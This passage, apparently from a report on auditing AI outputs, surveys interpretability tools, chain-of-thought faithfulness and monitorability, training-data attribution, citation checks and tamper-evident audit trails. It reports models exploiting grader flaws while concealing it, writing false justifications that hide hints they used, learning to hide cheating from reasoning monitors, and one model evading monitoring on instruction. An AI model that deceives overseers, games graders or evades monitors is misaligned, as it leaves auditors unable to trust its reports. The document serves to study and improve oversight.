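The paper acknowledges that the lens is approximate and incomplete. Unless researchers extend it, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that the states the lens captures account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. The reply is that this small part matters a great deal for deliberate reasoning, because when the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex inferences.

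Another experiment shows the limit of that reply. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens's representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked about the language, the model answered "French", but it continued the passage in Spanish. A model might likewise leave an allergy out of a summary through routine processing that the lens doesn't detect. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the basic findings on an open-weight model, and *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on another open model.

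### Auditing the interpretations

Replication matters because two competent teams can explain the same behaviour differently. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about one mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because of their experimental methods. A hospital that had relied on either one could not have discovered this.

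Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticisms at any time, and a system for tracing each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, much as engineers link an aircraft requirement to its test results. They also suggest that auditors check whether researchers have reported results on random examples as well as favourable ones, and whether they have run the method on a network with random weights, where a sound method ought to do worse. The second check matters because, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, common interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders were similar on trained and randomised models in several settings.

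One objection is that the field is too young for standards, and that a checklist could make weak work look rigorous. Lan and colleagues accept much of this. They propose minimal guidelines that researchers can keep revising, and say nobody should rely on such a system until people have tested it in practice.

### Questions an auditor can ask

Circuit tracing can sometimes give an auditor a partial explanation, supported by an intervention, of why a model produced a particular output. An auditor could reasonably try it on a summary that omitted a penicillin allergy. The graph might show that the allergy features were active but had little influence on the text, or it might consist mostly of error nodes, which represent computation the method could not explain.

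It is usually easier to establish whether a particular concept is active. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic graders used in training, and not to reveal that it did so. A feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one when the same text lacked the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one sign of this training, adding an unrequested rhyme to a poem, from about 48% to 12%. However, Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the hidden goal, which made the right features much easier to find.

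An auditor can also get a useful warning of an error without an explanation of it. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a model that operates websites and often tries to use buttons or search boxes that do not exist. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to predict these errors before the model wrote anything. Given one invalid and one valid action, the probe rated the invalid one as riskier about 80% of the time. But the researchers could not find a compact circuit behind the errors, and existing sparse autoencoders yielded no interpretable features for them. Adjusting the model's internal state along the probe's direction fixed 85% of the errors but spoiled 7% of the valid actions, and much of the benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the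 available actions.

None of these methods can yet rule out a behaviour on every input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a pragmatic approach to interpretability, which aims at tools for particular safety tasks, from an ambitious one, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. Only something close to the complete account could show that no input will ever make the model omit an allergy. They also list false confidence from partial understanding among the field's risks, and an auditor can easily gain it by searching for a harmful feature with an incomplete tool and finding nothing. The model may not have the feature, but the feature may also lie in the reconstruction error, have a different label or become active only on a prompt that nobody tried.

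## The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. An auditor can read this chain of thought without tools for decoding the network's internal state. For example, the reasoning behind the summary that omitted a penicillin allergy might include the line "daughter unsure about the penicillin reaction, leave it out". That line would prove what the model wrote, but it would be weaker evidence of why the model omitted the allergy.

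An explanation that a clinician requests afterwards is even weaker evidence, because it cannot have affected the summary. The chain of thought at least can, since the model rereads it while composing the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, the attribution graph showed one path estimating the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned how people explain addition separately from how to add. A later explanation may still direct the clinician to a real passage in the notes, which would then be the evidence.

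### Faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. They can't easily observe this directly, so they usually look for inconsistent behaviour, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether drug A acts faster than drug B and when asked whether B acts faster than A, giving plausible reasons each time. The answers contradict each other, so at least one set of reasons cannot be what determined the model's answer.

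Monitorability is a weaker property. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can tell from it what matters about the model's behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) applies the term to whole systems and also counts actions and outputs as evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of monitorability, legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

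A model's written reasoning can be monitorable without being fully faithful. If a programming model writes that it will fake a test result and then does so, a monitor can catch the faking even if the rest of the text misdescribes how the model found the trick. An auditor looking for specific faults can therefore accept some unfaithfulness, as long as it doesn't hide those faults.

### The hint experiment

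Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint. Suppose the model first answers B, and the hint is that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model still answers B, or switches to D, the researchers set the case aside. If it switches to C, they infer that the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

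- faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted answer with the hint acknowledged ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If 40 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, the acknowledgment rate is 25%.

Anthropic's April 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put six types of hint into questions from two standard benchmarks (Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so longer reasoning is not evidence of faithfulness. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than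 2% of the time, and often wrote false justifications instead (Exame, *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026).

Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relationship to model size. It also depended on the hint:

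| What the hint claimed | Rate of acknowledgement |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The low rates at the top of the table are a concern for hospitals, where an earlier summary or a consultant's opinion is more likely to influence the model than a stolen answer key is.

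Young's higher figures don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in his experiment and 39% in Anthropic's, and he attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The results also depend on the choice of judge, since a second method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% overall instead of 69.7%.

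The hint test may be too strict a measure of faithfulness. Exame describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For example, a hint might lead the model to examine option C first and find a real argument for it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The omission should still concern an auditor who wants to know what influenced the answer, though it may not matter for checking whether the argument is sound.

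Users who see only the final answer learn much less. Using a cruder keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A more mundane explanation is that the questions were multiple choice, with four options, and short answers leave out most of the reasoning.

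### Useful but fragile

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They call such monitoring a valuable opportunity that may not last.

The paper's main argument is based on the transformer, the design that nearly all leading models use. As a transformer computes each token, information moves from the lower layers to the higher ones. A result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A calculation with more successive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text. The paper concludes that models need the chain of thought as working memory for tasks that are hard enough, and that people can by default understand what it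 contains. Models often reason in writing on easier tasks too, though they don't need to.

This argument is more reassuring about an elaborate plan than about a careless summary. A model can leave out an allergy without a long calculation, so the cause may not appear in its written reasoning. Even on hard tasks, the written reasoning can look harmless while the reasoning that matters happens elsewhere. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the chain of thought only in addition to other safety methods. They also want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

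### How training can spoil the evidence

Suppose a developer trains a programming model with an automatic grader that checks the model's written reasoning and deducts points for any mention of cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns points for the finished program, training may favour hiding it. The reasoning would then mention cheating less often even though the model's behaviour hadn't improved, and an auditor would lose a warning sign.

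Developers can reduce this pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the graders and rewarding only the result, but some can still reach it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write agreeable answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable. Korbak and colleagues note that even showing the reasoning to users could backfire, because a developer might then train the model to make its reasoning look safe to avoid embarrassment. That training would make the disclosed text less useful for an audit.

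Developers can also expose a model's reasoning to graders by accident. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened during some of the training of its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment of the evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitorability, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. An auditor who wants to rely on a chain of thought therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model, which the text itself cannot show.

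Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that correcting a model's reasoning directly through training could make the model substantially safer, and that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's earlier findings were encouraging. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not appear to reduce monitorability much. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' poor control over their reasoning text as a safeguard.

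OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind this statement. After Astra performed a task, a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced it. The monitor received only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and final output, or all of these. Its score combined the share of cases it correctly flagged, among those where the behavior occurred, with the share it correctly cleared, among those where it did not, so it could not score well by flagging everything.

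Monitors that read only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. But it persisted in one set of health questions, where adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers on these questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so an auditor might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

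Astra also had much more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI instructed the models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

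Astra can also do more without written reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, without written working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take strong students an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take them about six minutes. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing.

Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors that could see Astra's actions did much better than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that, in simulated work, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if the monitor in that simulation read the reasoning along with the actions, as OpenAI's production monitor does, some of the drop could be because Astra's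 reasoning was less revealing.

The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to stronger initial training and some changes in architecture. It links models' greater control over their written reasoning to reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder. According to Fortune (2026), some safety experts worry that Astra's looped design, which can repeat internal steps before writing a token, will encourage other companies to build models whose reasoning nobody can read.

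A model's ability to control its written reasoning does not prove that it is deceptive. Инк, a Russian business publication, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors. But evidence of a broader decline in monitorability also comes from outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that in AISI's own tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

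### What an auditor may infer

Reasoning that shows a fault gives an auditor a lead. If the reasoning behind the summary mentions the daughter's doubts, she can check whether the notes record any. With enough access to the model, she can also delete that line and have the model continue from the edited text. If the allergy then reappeared in the summary, especially over repeated runs, that would suggest the line mattered. False alarms are still likely. In OpenAI's tests, some of Sol's reasoning looked suspicious because it contained shortcuts that the model later reversed.

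Reasoning that shows no fault is much weaker evidence than reasoning that shows one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain a certain fault, and the reasoning reveals it in 25% of those but wrongly suggests it in 2% of the others. Of the 43 summaries whose reasoning suggests the fault, 25 (58%) have it. Of the 957 whose reasoning doesn't, 75 have it, so the chance of a fault has fallen only from 10% to about 8%. If the reasoning revealed 90% of the faults instead of 25%, the chance would fall to about 1%.

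Clean reasoning can do harm if it persuades the reader. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in the records of another. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw the actions without the full reasoning, and 51% when it saw the actions and the full reasoning. OpenAI did not explain the result or give the number of records. Other tests have found that the reasoning helps monitors. An auditor would be wise to judge the notes and the summary before reading the model's justification.

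A hospital could run a version of the hint experiment to estimate how much its own system's reasoning reveals. It could take notes that clearly document an allergy, add a misleading remark that the allergy record is out of date, and count how often the summary omits the allergy and how often the reasoning mentions the remark. The result would apply only to that kind of error in the configuration tested.

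## Tracing an output to training data and retrieved documents

Suppose a hospital's system tells a nurse that "patients with a penicillin allergy should avoid amoxicillin". An auditor tracing the sentence could search the model's training data for the same words, estimate which training documents made the model more likely to write it, or read the documents that the system retrieved before answering. These methods can point to different documents. One web page can contain the exact sentence without having made the model more likely to write it, another can have made it more likely despite using different words, and a third can be cited without supporting the claim.

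### Searching for the same words

The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace searches the complete training data of its OLMo models for exact matches with parts of an answer. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, according to Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, that means 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Reading all of it for every answer would take far too long, so the system uses an index called a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end of the text, and the index lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. The text "check the dose then check the chart" has seven:

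1. chart
2. check the chart
3. check the dose then check the chart
4. dose then check the chart
5. the chart
6. the dose then check the chart
7. then check the chart

Suppose the model's answer contains "check the label". Alphabetically, this phrase belongs between entries 3 and 4. No entry begins with the whole phrase, but the entry that shares the longest opening with it must be one of these two. Entry 3 shares "check the", so that is the longest match starting at "check". The lookup is fast because each step halves the part of the list left to search, so a list of 4.6 trillion entries needs only a little over 40 steps.

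OLMoTrace does this from every position in the answer at once. It discards matches that run past the end of a sentence or lie inside a longer match. Of the rest, it keeps the longest and most unusual, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It then fetches up to ten passages for each match and ranks the documents by how many keywords they share with the question and answer. For answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and fetching the passages took 4.46 seconds on average.

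A match proves that the words were in the training data, and the auditor can open the document to see who wrote them. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is correct. The model may have learned the amoxicillin rule from thousands of differently worded pages, and would then have written the same sentence without the matching page. The page may also be wrong, or may quote the sentence to reject it.

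The lack of a match is weak evidence that an output has no source in the training data, because small changes in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tracing tool OLMoTrace was ineffective at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens after their variables had been renamed. Matches can also miss the part of an answer that matters most. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by an OLMo model, 86% of the matched tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision itself, though the decision was presumably also by far the shortest part.

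### Estimating a document's influence

To find out whether a document affected an output, researchers could train the model again without it and compare the results. They cannot do this for billions of documents, so they estimate the difference using influence functions, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

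- I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document and z′ is the output. L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L lists how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a document's gradient into the change it causes in the weights, which is smaller where the loss curves more sharply. A positive score means that removing the document would raise the loss on the output, so the document made the output more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training documents gives the size of the change in loss.

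Suppose a model has a single weight, w, which is its best guess at some number. Of its 100 training documents, 99 give the number as 5 and one gives it as 15. If the loss for a document that gives y is ½(w − y)², training settles on the average, 5.1. The odd document's influence on the answer 6 is then:

- gradient for the answer: 5.1 − 6 = −0.9
- gradient for the odd document: 5.1 − 15 = −9.9
- Hessian: 1
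- influence: (−0.9) × 1 × (−9.9) = 8.91

Dividing by 100 gives an estimate, without retraining, that removing the document would raise the loss on the answer by 0.089. Retraining without the document gives w = 5 and raises the loss from 0.405 to 0.5, an increase of 0.095, which is close to the estimate.

The formula works less well for language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers of large networks rarely train them that long. It also scores documents one at a time. If 50 web pages warn against amoxicillin, the model would probably still repeat the warning if any one of them were removed, so each page may get a low score even though the model learned the warning from them collectively.

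The calculation is also enormous. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports that the gradient for one training example takes up 16 GB in a model with 8 billion weights. The full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and replace the Hessian with a simpler approximation. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) used such shortcuts to score 3.8 million examples for a model with 70 billion weights. Its most accurate version stored about 1.3 terabytes of gradients and took 14 minutes to process 1,000 outputs. But the examples came only from the model's later training, and the researchers left the much larger initial corpus to future work.

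The shortcuts reduce accuracy. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, GPT-2, 400 more times on different subsets of its fine-tuning data. They compared the results with the predictions of four methods, using a correlation in which 1 means that a method ranked the results perfectly.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, step by step | 0.983 |
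| SOURCE | A few snapshots from training | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

An auditor who receives only the finished weights and the data cannot use the accurate method on the original training run.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why the estimates fail. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each one from. When each fact had one document, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each fact had 50, fewer than 10% of the right documents were in TRAK's top 50. EK-FAC fell less, from 70% to 45%. Plain keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names and terms in the invented facts. The researchers found that the evidence was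 concentrated in a few tokens of each document and that the methods diluted it by averaging over all of them. Changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

Real facts are harder to trace because the evidence for them is more scattered. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, then studied the facts that only the first model had learned. In one collection of texts, at best 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves, and in Wikipedia 26% did. Most of the high-scoring Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one half. These may not be mistakes, since training on many sentences about Paris may make a model more likely to name it. But an auditor looking for the page from which a model learned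 a wrong dose could easily get a list of pages that only mention the drug.

She could check the list by retraining, but that can take a lot of computation. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), computing the scores took 190 hours of processor time, while training the experiment's models, nearly all of them to check the scores, took about 5,700 hours on faster processors. She should also ask who chose the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

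### Knowing where the data came from

Finding a document is of limited use if nobody recorded where it came from or what happened to it before training. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish provenance, the record of a dataset's origin and creation, from lineage, the record of how it changed afterwards.

For a web page about amoxicillin, the developer would need to record the site, the author if known, and the date of capture. The licence, which is often missing, shows whether the developer was allowed to use the page. Hohensinner and colleagues describe an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets that drew attention to public datasets with unspecified licences. The filtering record would show whether a program had removed the page's table of exceptions. The version would show which copy of the dataset the developer used at each stage of training. If the publisher corrected a dose in 2025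 and the developer used a copy from 2023, the model learned the old dose, and an auditor who read only the current page would miss the error.

These records are hard to recover later. The survey describes a tool that uses a language model to work out undocumented changes to a table, and accepts an explanation if it reproduces the final version. But different edits can produce the same table, so a successful reconstruction does not prove which edits were made.

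If the training corpus is secret, outsiders cannot search it, estimate how much its documents influenced an output, check its licences or find out whether it contained the questions in a published test. They will also struggle to tell whether a bias came from the data or from the training method. The developer could run a tool like OLMoTrace for outsiders without publishing the corpus, but outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete.

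### Looking documents up and citing them

A hospital that uses a closed model can still control which documents the system consults when it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software splits a collection, such as the hospital's drug guide and a patient's notes, into short passages. It commonly converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a nurse asks whether the patient can have amoxicillin, the software converts her question in the same way and adds the closest passages to the model's input, each labelled with a letter. The model might answer, "No. The patient is allergic to penicillin (A), and amoxicillin is a penicillin (C)." The software then turns the letters into links to the passages.

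If the system logs the retrieved passages, the auditor can establish what the model received. Hohensinner and colleagues call this provenance-preserving attribution. They contrast it with provenance-inferring attribution, in which a system writes the answer first and then looks for sources that agree with it. Sources found that way may support the answer, but they do not show where it came from. Even when the system retrieved the passages first, the model may have answered from its training instead and cited the passages anyway.

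A citation can also lead to a real document that does not support the claim, an error that checking the link will not reveal. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) checked 4,863 citations by models that search the biomedical literature. Only 0.7% led nowhere, but a language model acting as judge found that 15.9% of the rest pointed to the wrong paper. A second judge put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for the efficacy of a COVID-19 vaccine but cited an eye study that never mentioned vaccines.

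The rates are worse in a product that the public uses. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI-written overviews above the search results. An automatic checker found support for 47.1% of the cited statements it could test. The checker was stricter than human readers, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which was not in any of the cited pages.

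The share of supported statements in an overview was unrelated to its accuracy by physicians' criteria, and overviews without citations did about as well as the others. Perhaps the model answered from its training and found matching sources afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. Training can also teach a model to format citations without supporting its claims. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical model that developers rewarded only for correct outcomes. The model kept the citation format, but 31.8% of its claims had either no citation or none that supported them.

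In law, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026, though wider use and closer checking may explain some of the growth. Legal support is also harder to judge. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited authority must support the claim in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. For example, an overturned judgment can be real and say what the brief claims, but still be worthless as authority.

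Automatic checkers help find errors, but they also raise false alarms that people must review. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55.0%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were false.

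Requiring the model to quote its sources word for word makes part of the check much easier. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests in turn whether each claim in a clinical answer has a citation, whether the quotation appears in the source, and whether it supports the claim. Ordinary software can do the second test by comparing the text, but the third takes judgement. The approach can work well on a small scale. In *Evidotes* (2026), a system for questions raised by online health posts, all the cited quotations supported the claim in about nine cases out of ten.

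None of these checks can detect an omission, because a missing statement has no citation to follow. In the audit by Agnoli and colleagues, omitted content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost. To discover that a summary omits a penicillin allergy, someone has to start from the patient's notes and look for the allergy in the summary.

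## Records that let an output be reconstructed

Suppose a reviewer finds that a discharge summary omits a penicillin allergy recorded in the patient's notes. The hospital then has to establish which configuration produced the summary and who approved it. If nobody recorded this at the time, the hospital may never find out, because the supplier may since have replaced the model and staff may have rewritten the instructions several times.

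Many organisations already keep some of the necessary records. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model at its release, and engineers use tracking software that logs the data, code and settings of each training run. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, argue that these records are incomplete, because a model card covers only one point in time and tracking software often omits who approved a change and on what conditions. They propose an audit trail that puts technical events and human decisions in one time-ordered record.

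### What to record

The trail begins before the hospital or bank is involved, and it continues for as long as the system is in use:

| Stage | Technical records | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Data sources and licences, filtering, training settings, test results | Permission to train, exceptions for particular data, release |
| Choosing a model | Name, version, supplier, licence terms | Who is responsible, intended and excluded uses |
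| Adaptation and testing | Further training data, instructions, document collections, tools, test results | Approval for release, with any conditions |
| Deployment | Version in service, settings, filters, which users have access | When to go live, who may change the system |
| Operation | Usage, filter activity, repeated tests, complaints | Response to each incident, such as restoring an older version |

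Every entry records its identifier, the time, the system, who or what acted, the type of event and the details. Further fields identify the model, dataset and deployment concerned, so an auditor can list everything that happened to one deployment in date order. The last two fields are hashes, which help reveal tampering, and the writer can add a digital signature.

Ojewale and colleagues give human decisions their own types of entry. An approval authorises something, such as using a dataset or releasing a version to more customers. A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, for example that the licences allow the intended use. Each entry names the person responsible and records their reasons, the scope of the decision and the supporting documents.

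Small pieces of code called emitters collect the technical entries. One is attached to the training program and records when training starts and ends and how the model scores. Another sits between users and the model and records each request. People enter their decisions through a form. All entries go into a store that only accepts additions, and an auditor uses a separate interface to check the store for tampering, filter the entries and compare releases. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show that engineers can add such an audit trail to common tools without changing much code. They have not yet studied how auditors would use it.

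Suppliers may refuse to share their logs. The design lets a supplier publish a signed reference to an entry, along with the model's version and a hash of its files. An auditor can then verify the link between the supplier's records and the hospital's without reading the supplier's confidential data.

### A mortgage complaint

In one of the paper's examples, a bank uses an assistant called BankGPT to answer customers' questions about mortgages. The bank has trained a supplier's model further on its own policies and past customer conversations, and connected it to a catalogue of current rates and eligibility rules. A customer follows the assistant's advice, but the bank's underwriters later tell her that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable for her income and risk profile. Her complaint reaches the compliance team months after the conversation.

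| Question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| When did she use the assistant, and which deployment answered? | Request and response entries |
| What did the assistant tell her? | The stored conversation |
| Which model version was in service? | Deployment entries |
| What instructions, settings and filters applied? | Configuration changes |
| Which rates and rules could the assistant look up? | The catalogue version |
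| Was she in a group approved to use it? | Rollout entries and the approval's scope |
| How had the bank trained and tested this version? | Training and evaluation entries |
| Who authorised it, and did anyone waive a control? | Approvals and risk waivers |

Suppose the audit trail shows that on 1 March the risk committee approved the assistant for explaining products but not for recommending them. On 8 March an engineer replaced the instruction "describe the available mortgages" with "suggest the most suitable mortgage", and no approval covers the change. The customer used the assistant on 12 March. From this, the bank can tell that the assistant was operating outside its approved scope and can identify the other customers who used it under the new instruction.

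The bank still doesn't know whether the new instruction caused the bad advice, since the old one might have produced it too. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events and not their causes. The bank could investigate the cause by running the customer's questions under both instructions, if it kept the questions and can still obtain the model.

### Detecting altered entries

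A hash chain makes it harder for someone who made an unapproved change to hide it later. A hash is a short value that a fixed formula calculates from data, and in a chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous hash. A toy formula could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the number in the new entry and keep the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 100.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
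|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve model version 12 | 100 × 31 + 12 = 3,112 | 112 |
| 2. Start using instructions version 7 | 112 × 31 + 7 = 3,479 | 479 |
| 3. Open the assistant to 40% of customers | 479 × 31 + 40 = 14,889 | 889 |

If someone changes the 7 in the second entry to a 6, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 478 instead of the stored 479. The forger could replace the stored hash with 478, but then the third entry's hash would be wrong, because 478 × 31 + 40 ends in 858, not 889. To hide a change, the forger therefore has to recalculate every later hash too. The toy formula is easy to cheat because many different entries give the same three digits. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard formula for which nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

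A forger who controls the whole store can still recalculate the chain to the end so that it looks consistent. The forger can also delete the last entry, because the first two remain valid without it. Ojewale and colleagues write that repeating the calculation reveals whether anyone has shortened the trail, but this is true only if the auditor has a copy of the latest hash from somewhere else. If an outside party had stored the 889, the auditor could detect both changes. Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping service for this.

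The hash chain cannot detect an event that nobody logged, such as an engineer editing the instructions directly on the server without triggering an emitter. It also cannot detect an entry that was false when it was logged. If a manager attests that testing is complete when it is not, the hashes will still match. An auditor can find some of these problems by comparing the trail with other evidence, for example by hashing the instructions now running on the server and comparing the result with the hash of the last recorded version.

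### Why a replay can give a different answer

Even with the full configuration and the customer's questions, the bank may not be able to reproduce the advice exactly. An operator can set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing one at random, but the same request can still produce different answers.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Starting with 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Starting with 4 + 4 gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but calculating each token takes a vast number of additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which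 one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

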